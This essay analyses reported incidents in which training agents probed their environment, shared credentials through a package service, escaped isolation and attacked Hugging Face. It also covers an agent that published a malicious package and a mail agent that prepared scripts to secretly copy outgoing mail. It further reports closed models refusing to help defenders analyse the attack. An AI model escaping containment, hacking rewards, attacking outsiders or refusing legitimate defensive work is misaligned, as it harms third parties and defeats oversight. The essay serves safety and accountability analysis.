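The engineers at the Saudi refinery made a similar mistake when they treated the first shutdown as a component fault. OpenAI's staff saw more of what was happening than those engineers did, but on 5 July they dealt with the holes in the service, and senior staff did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. Closing a hole works less well against agents that have learned to look for holes than it does against a random fault.

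OpenAI's later review found that training had encouraged this. Agents sometimes earned a reward after probing their environment in ways the task did not allow, and such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model. Quintin Pope was right that gradient descent is not itself an adversary, but here it rewarded adversarial behaviour without anyone having to intend it. The result resembles AIXI seizing its reward channel, except that OpenAI's agents never managed to improve their scores.

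The agents were trying to pass a test and openly discussed what they were doing in their reasoning, so the incident is not evidence of a hidden, long-term goal. That makes it less frightening, but also harder to reconcile with the view that developers can simply avoid building an adversary. OpenAI built one for a few days by combining persistence, tasks that could not be done honestly, and a way for agents to help each other.

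### When agents share what they find

OpenAI had isolated its agents from the internet and from one another, but they all used the same service to install software. That service let them communicate and eventually gave them a route out. It had the same effect as the shared network in an industrial plant. OpenAI now says that controls need to be independent and that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

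Communication also changes what a failure rate means. Suppose that each agent has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way to break in, and that 1,200 agents look independently. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 70%.

On average, about 1.2 of the agents get in if they can't communicate, but about 840 do if the agent that succeeds can tell all the others how. The 700 attackers at Hugging Face had this kind of advantage. On 10 July one agent found working credentials and posted them, and hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day, after another agent had reproduced and shared a way in.

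Suppose safeguards make each agent 100 times less likely to find a way in. The probability that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds falls to 1.2%, but with 100,000 agents it is 63%. Testing agents one at a time would therefore lead a developer to underestimate the risk from a system in which many of them can communicate.

The message board also worked somewhat like a prompt injection. According to OpenAI, one cause of the incident was messages that led other models to depart from their goals. An agent would find a request or an assignment posted by another agent and start working for that agent. Each recruit was therefore a target before it became an attacker, although, unlike the mail agent, it already had a reason to cheat.

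The agents had security problems of their own. ITWeb reports that after some began to impersonate others, the agents started signing their messages cryptographically. Any honest group of agents would need something similar, because if each agent trusts whatever the others send, a stranger who deceives one may be able to deceive them all.

### Other people's security

OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The incident was both a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system harmed the outside world, and a security breach for Hugging Face, whose staff had to respond as they would have to a criminal.

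Security at Hugging Face had come to depend on safety at OpenAI, the reverse of the usual claim that safety depends on security. This also undermines a common way of deciding who needs protection, by asking who has the means and motive to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that Hugging Face was a shortcut, not the ultimate target. A company that no criminal would bother with might still hold something that an agent could use to finish a task. If capable agents are common and poorly contained, fewer operators can assume that their systems will be left alone.

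The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that people had already exposed on the internet and flaws in the company's own software. A human intruder might have used the same weaknesses. Perfect security would have protected the company whatever OpenAI did, but every organisation has flaws it hasn't found, so it matters how many agents are searching for them.

Safeguards on other models made Hugging Face's defence harder. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report, quotes Thomas Wolf, one of the company's founders, as saying that closed models refused to help analyse the attack. The company instead used an open model that it could adapt and run on its own computers. Filters that block criminals from getting attack methods can also block the people under attack, unless developers give defenders a way to get access.

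The problem extends beyond OpenAI. During a test, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 published a malicious software package after finding setup instructions that referred to a nonexistent package. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the package ran on 15 real systems, and the agent used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. By SC Media's summary, OWASP, a software security nonprofit, advises that written instructions alone cannot reliably contain agents and recommends isolated networks, narrow permissions and monitoring.

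Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable. They seem right, because containment protects outsiders from an unsafe agent only while it holds, and the agent itself may try to escape. Alignment makes such attempts less frequent. OpenAI's experience gives no reason to rely on either containment or alignment alone.

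### Who answers for an agent

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour, instead of the environment OpenAI designed and its managers' decisions, risk giving the company a defence.

The facts give them plenty of support. People at OpenAI trained a model for persistence, gave it tasks that nobody had solved, removed its usual safeguards and let the test continue after an alert. These facts are consistent with the agents having attacked without direction. Both the agents' behavior and the company's decision to run the test need explaining. Calling the agents misaligned helps explain their behavior, but it doesn't excuse anyone involved.

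California made a similar argument when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, the state accuses the company of inadequate testing and safeguards and says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. California also alleges that an agent escaped during training on 20 September, and that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these allegations, and the losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks.

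OpenAI rejects the charge that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, the company says that it has strengthened its monitoring and that the suit singles out one developer for a problem all the large ones share. It has also started a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations examine its internal systems, though it can still withhold some material. If other people's security depends on a developer's safety work, they have good reason to want such checks, because they cannot inspect the work themselves.

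### The mail agent again

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed an incident that combines the two kinds of danger. A month earlier, during training, an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* that the software then replaced the agent's history with a summary, a routine way of saving space. The summary was accurate, but the agent started looking for an unrelated script about vehicle costs. When it found none, it prepared scripts that would secretly copy outgoing mail to an outside address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's automatic monitoring detected the case.

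No outsider had planted an instruction. The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour "might be rooted in interventions involved in training models to resist prompt injections". The company says it is uncertain, and a few unexecuted scripts from one training run are weak evidence. But if the explanation is right, training meant to stop people from stealing mail led an agent to prepare to leak it unprompted. Developers would have to check how security training affects an agent's ordinary behaviour, just as safety engineers check what else a software patch changes.

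A limit outside the model would have worked in either case. If separate software lets an agent send mail only to addresses its owner has approved, that software blocks the copy whether a stranger asked for it or the agent came up with the idea itself, and the owner doesn't need to know which. After July, though, whoever writes that software has to assume that the agent may attack it too.
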